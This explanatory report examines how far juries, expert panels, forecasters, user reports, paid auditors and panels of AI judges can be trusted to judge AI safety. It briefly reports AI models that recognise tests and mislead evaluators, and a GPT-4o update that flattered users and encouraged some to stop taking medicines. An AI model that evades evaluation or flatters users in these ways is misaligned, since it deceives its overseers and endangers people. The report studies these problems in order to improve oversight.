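High agreement does not show that either side was right. Excluding hung juries, Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, put agreement between judge and jury at 80% in the older study and 77% in the newer one. He calculated that they would have agreed 62% of the time by chance alone, because both convict most defendants. He also reported a kappa of 0.47 for the older trials and 0.38 for the newer ones, on a scale where 0 means they agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 means they always agree.

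Spencer then showed how to get from agreement to an estimate of accuracy without knowing any of the correct verdicts. In the simplest version, judge and jury are each right with probability *p* and err independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate *a* is

*a* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²,

which gives

*p* = ½ × [1 + √(2*a* − 1)].

An agreement rate of 77% therefore implies an accuracy of 87%, and 80% implies 89%. The equation has a second solution, in which judge and jury are right only 13% or 11% of the time and agree because they are usually both wrong. Agreement rates alone cannot rule that out, so Spencer assumed the higher figure was correct.

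He also expected these figures to be too high, because judge and jury hear the same witnesses and are likely to be misled together. If each is right with probability *p* and their errors have correlation *r*, they disagree in a share 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) of cases. Agreement of 77% implies an accuracy of 79% if *r* is 0.3, but only 64% if *r* is 0.5. So if a citizens' jury and an expert panel agreed on 77% of AI systems, a regulator would know very little about how often either was right unless she also knew how much of their evidence they shared.

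With stronger assumptions, Spencer estimated that juries in the newer trials convicted about 25% of the defendants who were not guilty and acquitted about 14% of those who were. He found judges slightly more accurate overall, but juries less likely to convict the innocent. The estimates are rough (the 25% figure has a standard error of 7 percentage points) and apply only to the trials in the study.

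Convicting an innocent defendant corresponds to a false alarm, and acquitting a guilty one to a false clearance. By that analogy, a lay jury would leave more unsafe AI systems in use than a judge would. But criminal courts deliberately favour acquittal by requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt. A safety body that feared a catastrophe might need the opposite rule, withdrawing a system on a fairly small probability of harm. These trials don't show how well lay people would apply such a rule. The judges' answers were also hypothetical, while the juries were deciding whether to convict someone.

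### Two expert committees, the same paper

The case for trusting expert panels is weaker if their verdicts depend heavily on which experts sit on them. NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, has tested this twice by sending the same papers to two independent committees.

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisited the first experiment, which they had run as the conference's organisers in 2014. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, describe a larger repetition in 2021, in which they duplicated a random tenth of the submissions without telling the reviewers. Of the 882 duplicated papers still under review when the first reviews went out to authors, 203 (23%) were accepted by only one committee. If the committees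 had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed about 35%.

Since the conference rejects most papers, much of the agreement was on papers that both committees rejected. In 2021, one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. For 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous. A unanimous panel therefore gives less assurance than it seems to, because another panel might unanimously decide the opposite.

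In 2021 the committees agreed more often than chance would predict, corresponding to a kappa of about 0.35. Kappa was 0.38 for judges and juries in the later trials, and a version of kappa for several raters was also 0.38 for the fact-checkers' categories. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, and kappa depends on how common each verdict is. But experts can evidently disagree with each other about as much as a judge disagrees with 12 lay people, so disagreement between a crowd and one set of experts may be weak evidence of the crowd's competence or incompetence.

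Cortes and Lawrence traced the disagreement to the reviewers' scores. After correcting for reviewers who were generally harsh or generous, they found that about half of the remaining variation reflected a paper's quality as reviewers commonly saw it, and half reflected opinions peculiar to one reviewer. Other evidence suggests that conference reviewing remains noisy. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) includes a comparison drawn from 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, in which independent reviewers agreed on how to rank two papers only 61% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) used public review scores to estimate that two committees at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, would have disagreed 20% to 25% of the time between 2017 and 2025, with no clear trend. However, one version of the method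 made committees look more consistent than the 2021 experiment had found them.

The committees agreed less often when they had to pick out something rare. In 2021, one committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. The two sets of reviewers also flagged 23 and 22 papers for ethical review and agreed on only three, although random flagging would have produced less than one match on average. This result is probably the closest of these to a safety verdict, and it is discouraging. Unclear instructions may explain some of the disagreement, since reviewers were unsure which papers to flag.

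The organisers showed committee leaders the other committee's reviews of disputed papers. In 48% of the responses, the leaders called the paper a borderline case. In 45%, they stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7% did they concede that the other committee had been right. Some disputes had a more worrying cause, such as an error in a proof that only one committee had noticed. The organisers planned to accept any paper that either committee liked, but they rejected four of these because of what they considered a fatal flaw. In two more cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal, much as Anthropic and the government disagreed about the seriousness of the Fable 5 jailbreak.

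A verdict can be more repeatable without being better. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that chose papers by counting their references would agree perfectly and choose badly. As an outside check, they compared reviewers' scores with the number of citations the papers had seven years later. Among 414 accepted papers, the scores had no significant correlation with citations. Among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to have more citations, so reviewers seemed better at recognising weak papers than at ranking strong ones. Citations are a crude measure of quality, but most verdicts on AI safety have no comparable outside check.

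Conference reviewers have to judge novelty and importance, which are partly matters of taste. Experts who only had to say whether an exploit works would surely agree more often. They might agree less when asked whether an AI system is safe overall, since that depends partly on how much risk they consider acceptable. A regulator could measure agreement by occasionally sending the same system to two panels without telling either, as the conference did with a tenth of its papers. This added about 10% to the reviewers' workload, which seems worthwhile for learning how much a panel's verdicts depend on who is on it.

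### Forecasts and ratings of AI

Forecasts can be checked against events, so researchers can score them without relying on expert judgment. In 2022, 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament on the risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares their answers on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate.

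This result counts against the idea that only specialists can judge such questions, but it gives little support for letting electorates decide them. Superforecasters are selected as carefully as any expert panel, but for their record of accuracy rather than their knowledge of a subject. The result suggests that a regulator could fill some seats on a safety panel with people who have proved good at estimating probabilities. The finding covers four subjects together, so it does not show that the groups were equally accurate about AI. Thirty-eight questions are also too few to rule out a modest difference between the groups. If each question had a yes-or-no answer and a group got 75% of them right, its score would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

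The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a newer, three-year survey that repeatedly asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for probabilities about the future of AI. As its questions resolve, the survey could show how accurately lay people and specialists predict developments in AI, a comparison the other studies lack. Its early results mostly concern what people expect, and no one can yet check the accuracy of a forecast for 2040.

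LEAP already shows how much depends on the choice of experts. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that roughly half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The great majority of the panel's forecasts also fell far short of what AI company leaders were warning about. A government's choice between the panel and those leaders could determine the estimate it received, as could its choice between machine-learning researchers and safety specialists.

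The project also had a problem with question wording. When no clear event will settle a question, a survey can ask participants to predict what a group of people will later conclude. The pseudonymous commentator titotal described in detail an error involving a LEAP question of this kind, and the institute revised its report. The same confusion could damage a safety vote. A member asked whether her panel will find a system unsafe has to guess her colleagues' opinions, and her answer may add nothing to what is known about the system.

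Researchers have also asked varied groups of people to rate individual AI outputs. In an early example, the DICES dataset of 2023, raters of different ages, genders and ethnic backgrounds judged the same chatbot conversations for safety. The dataset kept each rater's answer, which shows disagreements between groups that a single majority label would have hidden. Such ratings are good evidence of what different people find harmful or offensive. They are much weaker evidence of whether a system like Fable 5 is safe, because an attacker can split a dangerous task into requests that each look harmless, and raters could judge every reply correctly and still miss the attack.

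### What only users can report

In all these studies, participants judged cases they were given. The users of a deployed AI system can also supply cases, by describing failures that nobody thought to test for. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) begins with OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users complained online that the updated model endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medicines. OpenAI had not anticipated the problem, and it withdrew the update about a week later, after many people had posted about the same behaviour.

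Dai and colleagues think OpenAI was lucky because the model's habit of flattering and agreeing with users affected almost everyone, and examples were often funny, so they spread quickly. Around the same time, people on Reddit were describing severe mental health crises that seemed to follow weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. National magazines covered these accounts, but mostly as stories about individuals, which Dai and colleagues suspect made them less persuasive as evidence of a fault in the system. A failure that affects only a small group, or is dull to read about, may never attract attention.

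They propose a permanent channel for such evidence, called aggregated individual reporting. Anyone affected by a particular AI system can report a specific experience with it. An administrator pools the reports over time, looks for patterns, and acts when a pattern meets some condition. The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outside body such as a government agency or charity. A developer could withdraw an update, a hospital could change its rules for using a product, and an outside body could investigate further, go to the press or sue.

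The model for this is the system that American health agencies use to collect reports of harm after vaccination. One report of heart inflammation proves little, since some people would develop it anyway. Reports point to a possible risk if they are more frequent after a particular vaccine than the usual rate of the condition would explain. Doctors noticed cases of heart inflammation early on with the COVID-19 vaccines, but only later analysis of the reports suggested that the added risk was confined to younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that breaking the reports down by age and sex from the start would have revealed this sooner.

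Dai and colleagues contrast this with the complaints database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau forwards each complaint to the bank, which has to reply. Outside researchers have found troubling patterns in the database, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that resulted. Anthropic's public programme for submitting jailbreaks could have the same weakness if the company fixed each jailbreak separately and nobody looked for patterns across the submissions.

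The main advantage of having many users is that they encounter rare failures that testing would probably miss. Suppose that a model fails seriously once in a million uses. Evaluators who run 100,000 representative tests have about a 10% chance of seeing a failure. If the public uses the model 100 million times, it will fail about 100 times, and even if people report only one failure in 20, the administrator will receive about five reports. Neither an expert panel nor a citizens' assembly could produce this evidence through deliberation alone.

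People who report problems with a model are describing events, not voting, and an investigator can often check a report by reading the transcript or repeating the request. If 500 people report that a model gave them dangerous medical advice, those reports matter even if a hundred million other users are satisfied. But somebody still has to compare the harm with the model's benefits before deciding whether to withdraw it. A small panel can therefore use the experience of a huge public without giving that public the decision.

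Reports also shouldn't be counted as votes, because the people who report are not a fair sample. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that some groups report more readily than others, that many users will never hear about the reporting channel, and that people may file false reports to damage a product. Publicity can produce a surge of reports even when the system has not changed. A hundred reports could come from a hundred failures or ten thousand, depending on how many go unreported. In earlier work on loan decisions, Dai and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by assuming limits on how much reporting rates could vary between groups. Their method tests repeatedly, as reports arrive, whether any group is suffering disproportionate harm, and controls the risk of a false alarm.

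Dai and colleagues see reporting as part of democratic control over AI. They argue that consent to be governed has to continue for as long as a government holds power, and that people should likewise be able to object to an AI system after its release. Their design lets users report failures, but it leaves the response to whoever runs the reporting channel, and users cannot compel them to act. A developer that runs its own channel has the best information and can fix the system at once, but it can also ignore the reports or keep them private. An outside administrator has no interest in ignoring or hiding them, but it has little other information, cannot change the system, and may run out of money.

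The method also works better for some dangers than for others. A doctor who uses an AI program to write up appointments can see when it gets a prescription wrong, and clinicians' reports have helped researchers identify errors in such programs that could affect patients' safety. But someone whose computer is broken into may never learn that the attacker used an AI model, let alone which one. Dai and colleagues would accept reports from people who never used the system, but those people can report only harm that they can trace to it. Reports may therefore miss the most important failures of a model whose main danger is its skill at finding software flaws.

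## Field evidence on evaluators and those who pay them

The victims of a cyberattack may never learn that an AI model was involved, so any body that judges a model like Fable 5 has to rely heavily on evaluators. These evaluators usually need something from the developer whose model they test, such as money, computing power or early access to the next model.

### Two meanings of independence

In a jury theorem, evaluators are independent if their errors are unrelated, while in everyday use an evaluator is independent if it doesn't depend on the party it judges. Evaluators can be independent in one sense but not the other. Those who take nothing from a developer may still make related errors if its model recognises tests and misleads them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports growing worry in the field about models that recognise tests. Conversely, evaluators who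 work for rival companies may have biases that partly cancel out.

When all the evaluators depend on the same developer, their errors become correlated. Suppose each of nine evaluators recognises an unsafe system 80% of the time, independently of the others. A majority will catch 98% of unsafe systems. Now suppose the developer presses the evaluators for good reports on half of its unsafe systems, perhaps those with the most money at stake, and an evaluator under pressure reports the danger only 40% of the time. Each evaluator now catches an average of 60% of unsafe systems.

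If each evaluator were pressured separately, a majority of nine would catch 73% of unsafe systems and a majority of 101 would catch 98%. But one developer pressures all of them over the same systems, so the nine catch 62% and the 101 catch only 51%. The correlation between their errors is one in six, so any number of evaluators is equivalent to at most six independent votes.

### The Gujarat experiment

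In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory hired and paid an audit firm, which visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the state's pollution regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificates.

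The regulator, the auditors and the factories all told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that the audits were unreliable (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Factories typically paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile factory, the most common type of factory. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

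With the regulator's help, Duflo and colleagues tested a different arrangement on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half to new rules for 2009 and 2010. Each of these factories had to accept an auditor whom the researchers picked at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Staff from engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

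Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of factories under the old rules, without warning their auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these factories met the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the re-checks were above it. Auditors also reported levels between 75% and 100% of the limit for 73% of the factories, compared with only 19% in the re-checks. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors were inventing figures that would pass without attracting attention.

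Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest auditors.

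On these figures, adding auditors and deciding by majority vote would have helped under the new rules but not under the old ones. The re-checks found that about 44% of readings under the old rules should have shown a violation, so auditors caught roughly 35% of violations. Three such auditors voting on each factory would have caught about 28%, assuming they erred independently. By the same rough calculation, one auditor under the new rules caught about 86% of violations, and a majority of three would have caught about 95%.

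Factories under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories and from water pollution, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or ordered the power cut off in more than 70% of cases where a factory exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the excess was under one and a half times the limit. A few extremely dirty factories under the old rules account for part of the average reduction, which shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings.

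Because every factory under the new rules got the whole package, the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. The pollution that auditors reported under the new rules jumped as soon as the bonuses began, which is weaker evidence that linking pay to accuracy mattered. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without re-checks, an auditor could pocket the higher fee or share it with the factory, and if factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in work.

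The reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought about $7,300 in benefits, although Duflo and colleagues call these estimates far from definitive. They also warn that two years may be too short to show whether the people doing the re-checks would eventually collude with the auditors.

An AI regulator could copy the design by having a second evaluator repeat a random sample of the first one's tests. This would work well for checking a claim that a particular jailbreak fails, because anyone with access to the model can try it again, but less well for judging whether a model is safe overall. Two honest evaluators might disagree on that, and a bonus for matching the second evaluator could reward conformity more than accuracy.

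### Votes and money at the Food and Drug Administration

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, compared the advisory votes of the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) drug committees from 2010 to 2021 with the agency's actions as of November 2022. The FDA had followed 262 of 298 votes, or 88%. Two earlier studies they cite found rates of 78% and 72% for earlier periods.

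When the agency departed from its advisers, it was mostly to approve drugs they had opposed. It approved 97% of the new drugs that committees had supported and a third of those they had opposed. Some of the approvals against advice came years later, when new evidence may have justified them, but the agency rarely called a committee back to look at that evidence. One year after the votes, it had followed 85% of the favourable ones and 88% of the unfavourable ones. It also approved aducanumab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, despite a nearly unanimous vote against it.

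Votes on drugs already on sale are a closer parallel to judging a deployed AI system, but committees voted on safety measures for such drugs only 28 times in 12 years, and only seven of those votes were about withdrawing a drug. The agency followed 23 of the 26 safety votes that Daval and colleagues could classify and took no action in the other three. But it was sometimes stricter than its advisers. It had approved two uses of a cancer drug early, on incomplete evidence, and it asked for their withdrawal after the committee had voted to keep them.

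High agreement does not prove that the votes changed the FDA's decisions. If the votes on new drugs had been unrelated to those decisions, the two would still have matched about 62% of the time, because both usually favoured approval. The actual match of 88% gives a kappa of about 0.68, well above the 0.38 for judges and juries. But the judges recorded their verdicts before hearing the jury's, while the FDA already knew how its committee had voted. Daval and colleagues suggest that the advisers may persuade the agency or predict what it would have done anyway, or that the agency may arrange a committee to favour the result it wants.

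There is some evidence on whether the FDA uses temporary committee seats to get the answer it wants. If it does, temporary members' votes should match its decisions more often than permanent members' votes. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* found that half the voters at 88 meetings were temporary members. Their votes matched the agency's decisions 87.5% of the time, compared with 80.7% for permanent members, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

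The FDA also decides whether to consult its advisory committees at all. The number of committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. An expert panel on AI could have an excellent record and still have little influence if the officials it advises can choose not to convene it.

*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) examined whether committee members' votes were associated with their financial interests. The data covered 15 years and almost 16,000 votes from about 380 meetings, according to The Milbank Quarterly (2016), which published the study. Members whose only financial ties were to the company seeking approval were more likely to vote in its favour. Members with ties to several companies showed no such bias.

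You would expect this pattern if depending on a single company matters more than simply taking industry money. A consultant to five drug companies has less to lose by annoying one of them, and some of the others may be its competitors. But a company may also hire experts who already think well of its drug, in which case the tie would not have caused the favourable vote.

Even a real bias may seldom change a committee's decision. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) reports on research that found little practical effect on voting outcomes. This is compatible with Pham-Kanter's result. Suppose that each member of a committee of 15 would vote for a harmful drug 30% of the time, and that an exclusive tie to its maker raises this to 50%. If no members have ties, a majority backs the drug 5% of the time. This rises to about 6% if one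 member has a tie and 50% if all 15 do. A committee can therefore tolerate a few conflicted members as long as most members have no conflict, which is not true of a panel of evaluators who all need the same developer's goodwill.

### Who hires AI evaluators

Developers choose most of their own outside evaluators and largely set the terms. Under the accord that six American companies signed in September, each company is still to hire its own external auditor, as factories in Gujarat did under the old rules. The evaluators who spoke to NPR said there were no standards for how they should work with developers or what their reports should include.

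Outside evaluators often have little time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release but got four. According to the voluntary standard under which SecureBio disclosed this, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing group, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the companies have all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms.

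A short test produces errors even if everyone is honest. If an evaluator has the same chance of finding a flaw each day, and 20 days would give a 90% chance of finding it, four days give only a 37% chance. When all evaluators have the same deadline, they all tend to miss flaws that take long to find, and their results will look like agreement that the model is safe.

Evaluators rely on developers for access and computing power as well as money. METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks, takes no payment from AI companies or their staff. But it disclosed that working with unreleased models and getting free computing power "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also shares a research centre with some AI company employees, and some of the people on the project in question had close personal relationships with AI company staff. Hatheway points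 out that organisations without a relationship with AI companies are often denied full access to models and training data. An evaluator that falls out with a developer may therefore lose the access it needs to do its work.

Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that the laboratories will keep working with them (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). His remark is evidence of an incentive, but it doesn't show that any evaluator has changed a finding. METR deserves some credit for disclosing its ties, since an evaluator that disclosed nothing could easily look more independent.

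Excluding everyone with ties to AI companies would remove much of the expertise. Andrew Freedman, who runs a non-profit that promotes independent checks on AI companies, says the whole field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, whose consultancy assesses the safety of complex systems, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. Whether a competent evaluator with some ties is better than a less competent one with none depends on how strong the ties are and whether anyone re-checks the work.

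### Evaluators inside the laboratories

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Six days later, the company named Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first partner. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), such evaluators can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about its release, talk directly to staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Sam Altman has said that OpenAI will give outside evaluators similar access.

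Embedding evaluators would largely solve the problem of the four-day test. An evaluator who has followed a model for months may notice a warning sign that appears in neither the finished product nor the report on it. Embedded evaluators could also keep following a model after release, as new evidence comes in. But Anthropic acknowledged that there are no standards yet for what they should be allowed to see or how they should report their findings. If they may report a serious flaw only to the developer, a regulator or citizens' assembly won't learn of it from them.

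Accenture's financial ties to Anthropic could bias its evaluations. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Under a separate arrangement, Accenture also promotes Anthropic's AI tools to other companies, so a damaging report could hurt sales of those tools. According to NPR, neither company's press release mentioned this possible conflict of interest.

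On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter setting out minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. Under these conditions, AI developers should not own or govern the evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on what they find. The Accenture partnership seems to fail the condition about other business, unless promoting Anthropic's tools is too small a part of Accenture's work to count as significant. The conditions would still allow a developer to choose its evaluator and pay it a fixed fee, whereas the researchers in Gujarat took both powers away from the factories.

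More evaluators may help. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* says that Anthropic planned to name other evaluators within weeks and that Accenture would also work for other developers. Anthropic was also discussing a role for METR, which would use its own funding. But David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

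If Accenture worked for several laboratories, it would depend less on any one of them, as was the case for the FDA advisers with ties to several companies. But all its clients would still be AI developers, which might share an interest in mild reports even though they compete. Several teams inside one laboratory would also see the same internal documents and talk to the same employees, so their errors would be more alike than those of teams working separately from outside.

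### California's plan for auditors

California has gone further than the federal government in regulating AI evaluators. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom sped up laws that create a registry of AI auditors and set standards for them. He also ordered a panel of experts to recommend further measures within two months, including ways to place approved outside auditors in AI laboratories, according to Engadget's *California governor wants to implement a kill switch for frontier AI models*.

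The four-member panel included Alondra Nelson, who led the White House science office under President Biden, and Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University. Its recommendations, which Newsom released in November, would make independent testing of AI models compulsory. The state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or technical skill. It would also consider assigning auditors to developers instead of letting them hire their own. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours, instead of the current 15 days. If a company refused to contain a dangerous system, state officials could order it to shut the system down immediately.

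The Gujarat experiment suggests that how auditors are assigned matters more than the panel's cautious wording implies. Under Gujarat's old rules, the regulator could already cancel auditors' certificates, yet auditors still missed most violations. A state can revoke a licence for a false report only if it finds out that the report was false. The re-checks in Gujarat served that purpose, but Jefferson Public Radio's summary of the California recommendations does not mention any re-checks.

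Payment is another difference. The panel would fund public computing with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, which assumes that the companies will keep paying them. Company payment need not cause trouble if the state chooses the auditor and fixes the fee in advance. If the company does both, a licence alone won't stop it from choosing the most lenient auditor on the register.

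The recommendations cover only catastrophic risks, which under California law means the risk of events such as one that kills more than 50 people or a cyberattack that causes a billion dollars in damage. Legislators could propose bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on incident reporting and the power to shut systems down. Under this plan, a small group of experts proposes the rules, an elected legislature decides whether to adopt them, and officials and licensed auditors judge individual models.

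### Britain's access to American models

The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body with its own budget, so it doesn't need money from AI companies. But it does need their models, and in September 2026 it lost access to some of them. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, it left the institute out of pre-release testing for the first time. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access.

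The dispute then seemed to widen. When Anthropic and OpenAI launched new models on 22 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share them with the institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Yet the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so either the policy was newer than the official suggested or the US government had not applied it consistently. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely.

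The block ended in October. On the 11th, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, and the next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When Bloomberg asked him how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

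These reports contain no evidence that the institute had offended anyone or softened a finding to regain access. Still, the episode suggests that public funding is not enough to make an evaluator independent. The institute gets models before release under voluntary agreements that a foreign government could interrupt with a request, so it has reason to stay on good terms with Washington as well as with the companies.

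Losing the institute also removes a second opinion. If only American officials and the developers' chosen evaluators test a model, its release may depend entirely on people who want the same American company to succeed. British testers have their own interests but are less likely to share that bias. A legal right of access would protect them better than a larger budget, although Britain cannot easily require access from a company that has not yet released its model there.

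### Whether larger bodies escape the pressure

A developer can win over a small panel by hiring a few of its members as consultants. It cannot hire a whole electorate, but it can pay for a campaign that reaches all voters at once and gives them a shared source of error. If most voters are only slightly more likely than chance to judge correctly, the campaign can change the result without misleading many of them.

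FDA drug committee meetings offer some evidence of how companies try to influence lay opinion. Besides experts, each committee normally includes one patient representative and one consumer representative. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of them, at least one of these representatives was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. At 11%, the group's donors included the company whose drug was under review. Those meetings often went ahead without public disclosure of the tie to the company.

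Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether these ties changed any votes, and a patients' group may support a drug because its members need it. But the study shows that seats for the public do not always go to people free of industry influence. Representatives often came from organised groups, which companies can fund.

Members of the public who speak at the hearings often have financial conflicts of interest. In a review of such conflicts, Prasad and his co-author describe a study of hearings on cancer drugs from 2009 to 2014, in which 31 of 103 identified speakers reported financial ties to the company seeking approval. An earlier study covered all the FDA's advisory committees from 2001 to 2004. Of the speakers who made a disclosure statement, 63% had a financial conflict of interest. However, 41% of speakers made no statement, and the share among them may differ.

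Sprout Pharmaceuticals combined these methods in support of flibanserin, its drug for low sexual desire in women. *FDA Advisory Committees and Industry-Funded Patient Advocacy*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, describes Even the Score, a campaign whose coalition included several advocacy organisations. Many people who spoke for the drug at the public hearing represented these organisations or had received money from Sprout, for example for travel. An earlier FDA committee had voted against the drug, but a later one voted for it, and the agency approved it. The campaign may have had nothing to do with the change, since Daval and colleagues found five other drugs that won a second vote after losing the first.

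These cases concern lay people at expert hearings, so they are only indirect evidence about legislatures and referendums. They suggest that a body open to the public needs disclosure rules as much as an expert panel does. Without such rules, a legislator who hears from 20 worried users of an AI model cannot tell whether its developer or a competitor paid for their travel.

A citizens' assembly has better protection because a lottery chooses its members. In the FDA study, about half of the patient and consumer representatives were affiliated with an advocacy organisation, and most of those held a leading position. A random sample of the public would contain few such people, and a company could not cultivate the members in advance because it would not know who they were. The company could still try to influence the speakers and the briefing papers.

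Choosing an assembly's members by lottery cannot correct false reports. Even honest and attentive citizens would have cleared most of the Gujarat factories that broke the limit on airborne particles if they had relied on the audits done under the old rules.

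## Experiments on shared errors in panels of AI models

A regulator short of trustworthy evaluators could use a panel of AI judges, including models from competitors of the developer under review. But models from rival companies can make the same mistakes, and researchers have recently measured how often they do.

### Why different models should err differently

To run a panel, an operator gives several models the same item, such as a chatbot's reply, with the same instructions. Each model returns a label or a score without seeing the others' answers, so the models can't copy each other. A program then counts the votes or averages the scores.

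Panels became popular after Verga and colleagues reported in 2024 that several small models from different developers could match or beat one large model as a judge. Any single model has quirks, such as favouring long answers or whichever answer comes first. If developers use different data and methods, their models should have different quirks, and a vote should cancel many of them out. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) traces this hope to Condorcet's theorem.

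Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. They compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. Two models guessing among the wrong options would agree a third of the time, but the average pair agreed on 60% of the questions both got wrong. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, pairs agreed on 42% of their joint errors, compared with 13% expected by chance.

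Models can agree on wrong answers more often than random guessing would predict because a well-written wrong option can tempt almost anyone, so which models agreed is more informative. In the larger set, sharing a company raised agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models also shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer picked the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

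They also marked the other models' answers against one model's answers. Wrong answers were marked correct whenever the marking model had made the same mistake, so this method overstated the accuracy of weaker models. An AI judge could likewise approve a system whose flaws it cannot recognise.

### The nine-judge study

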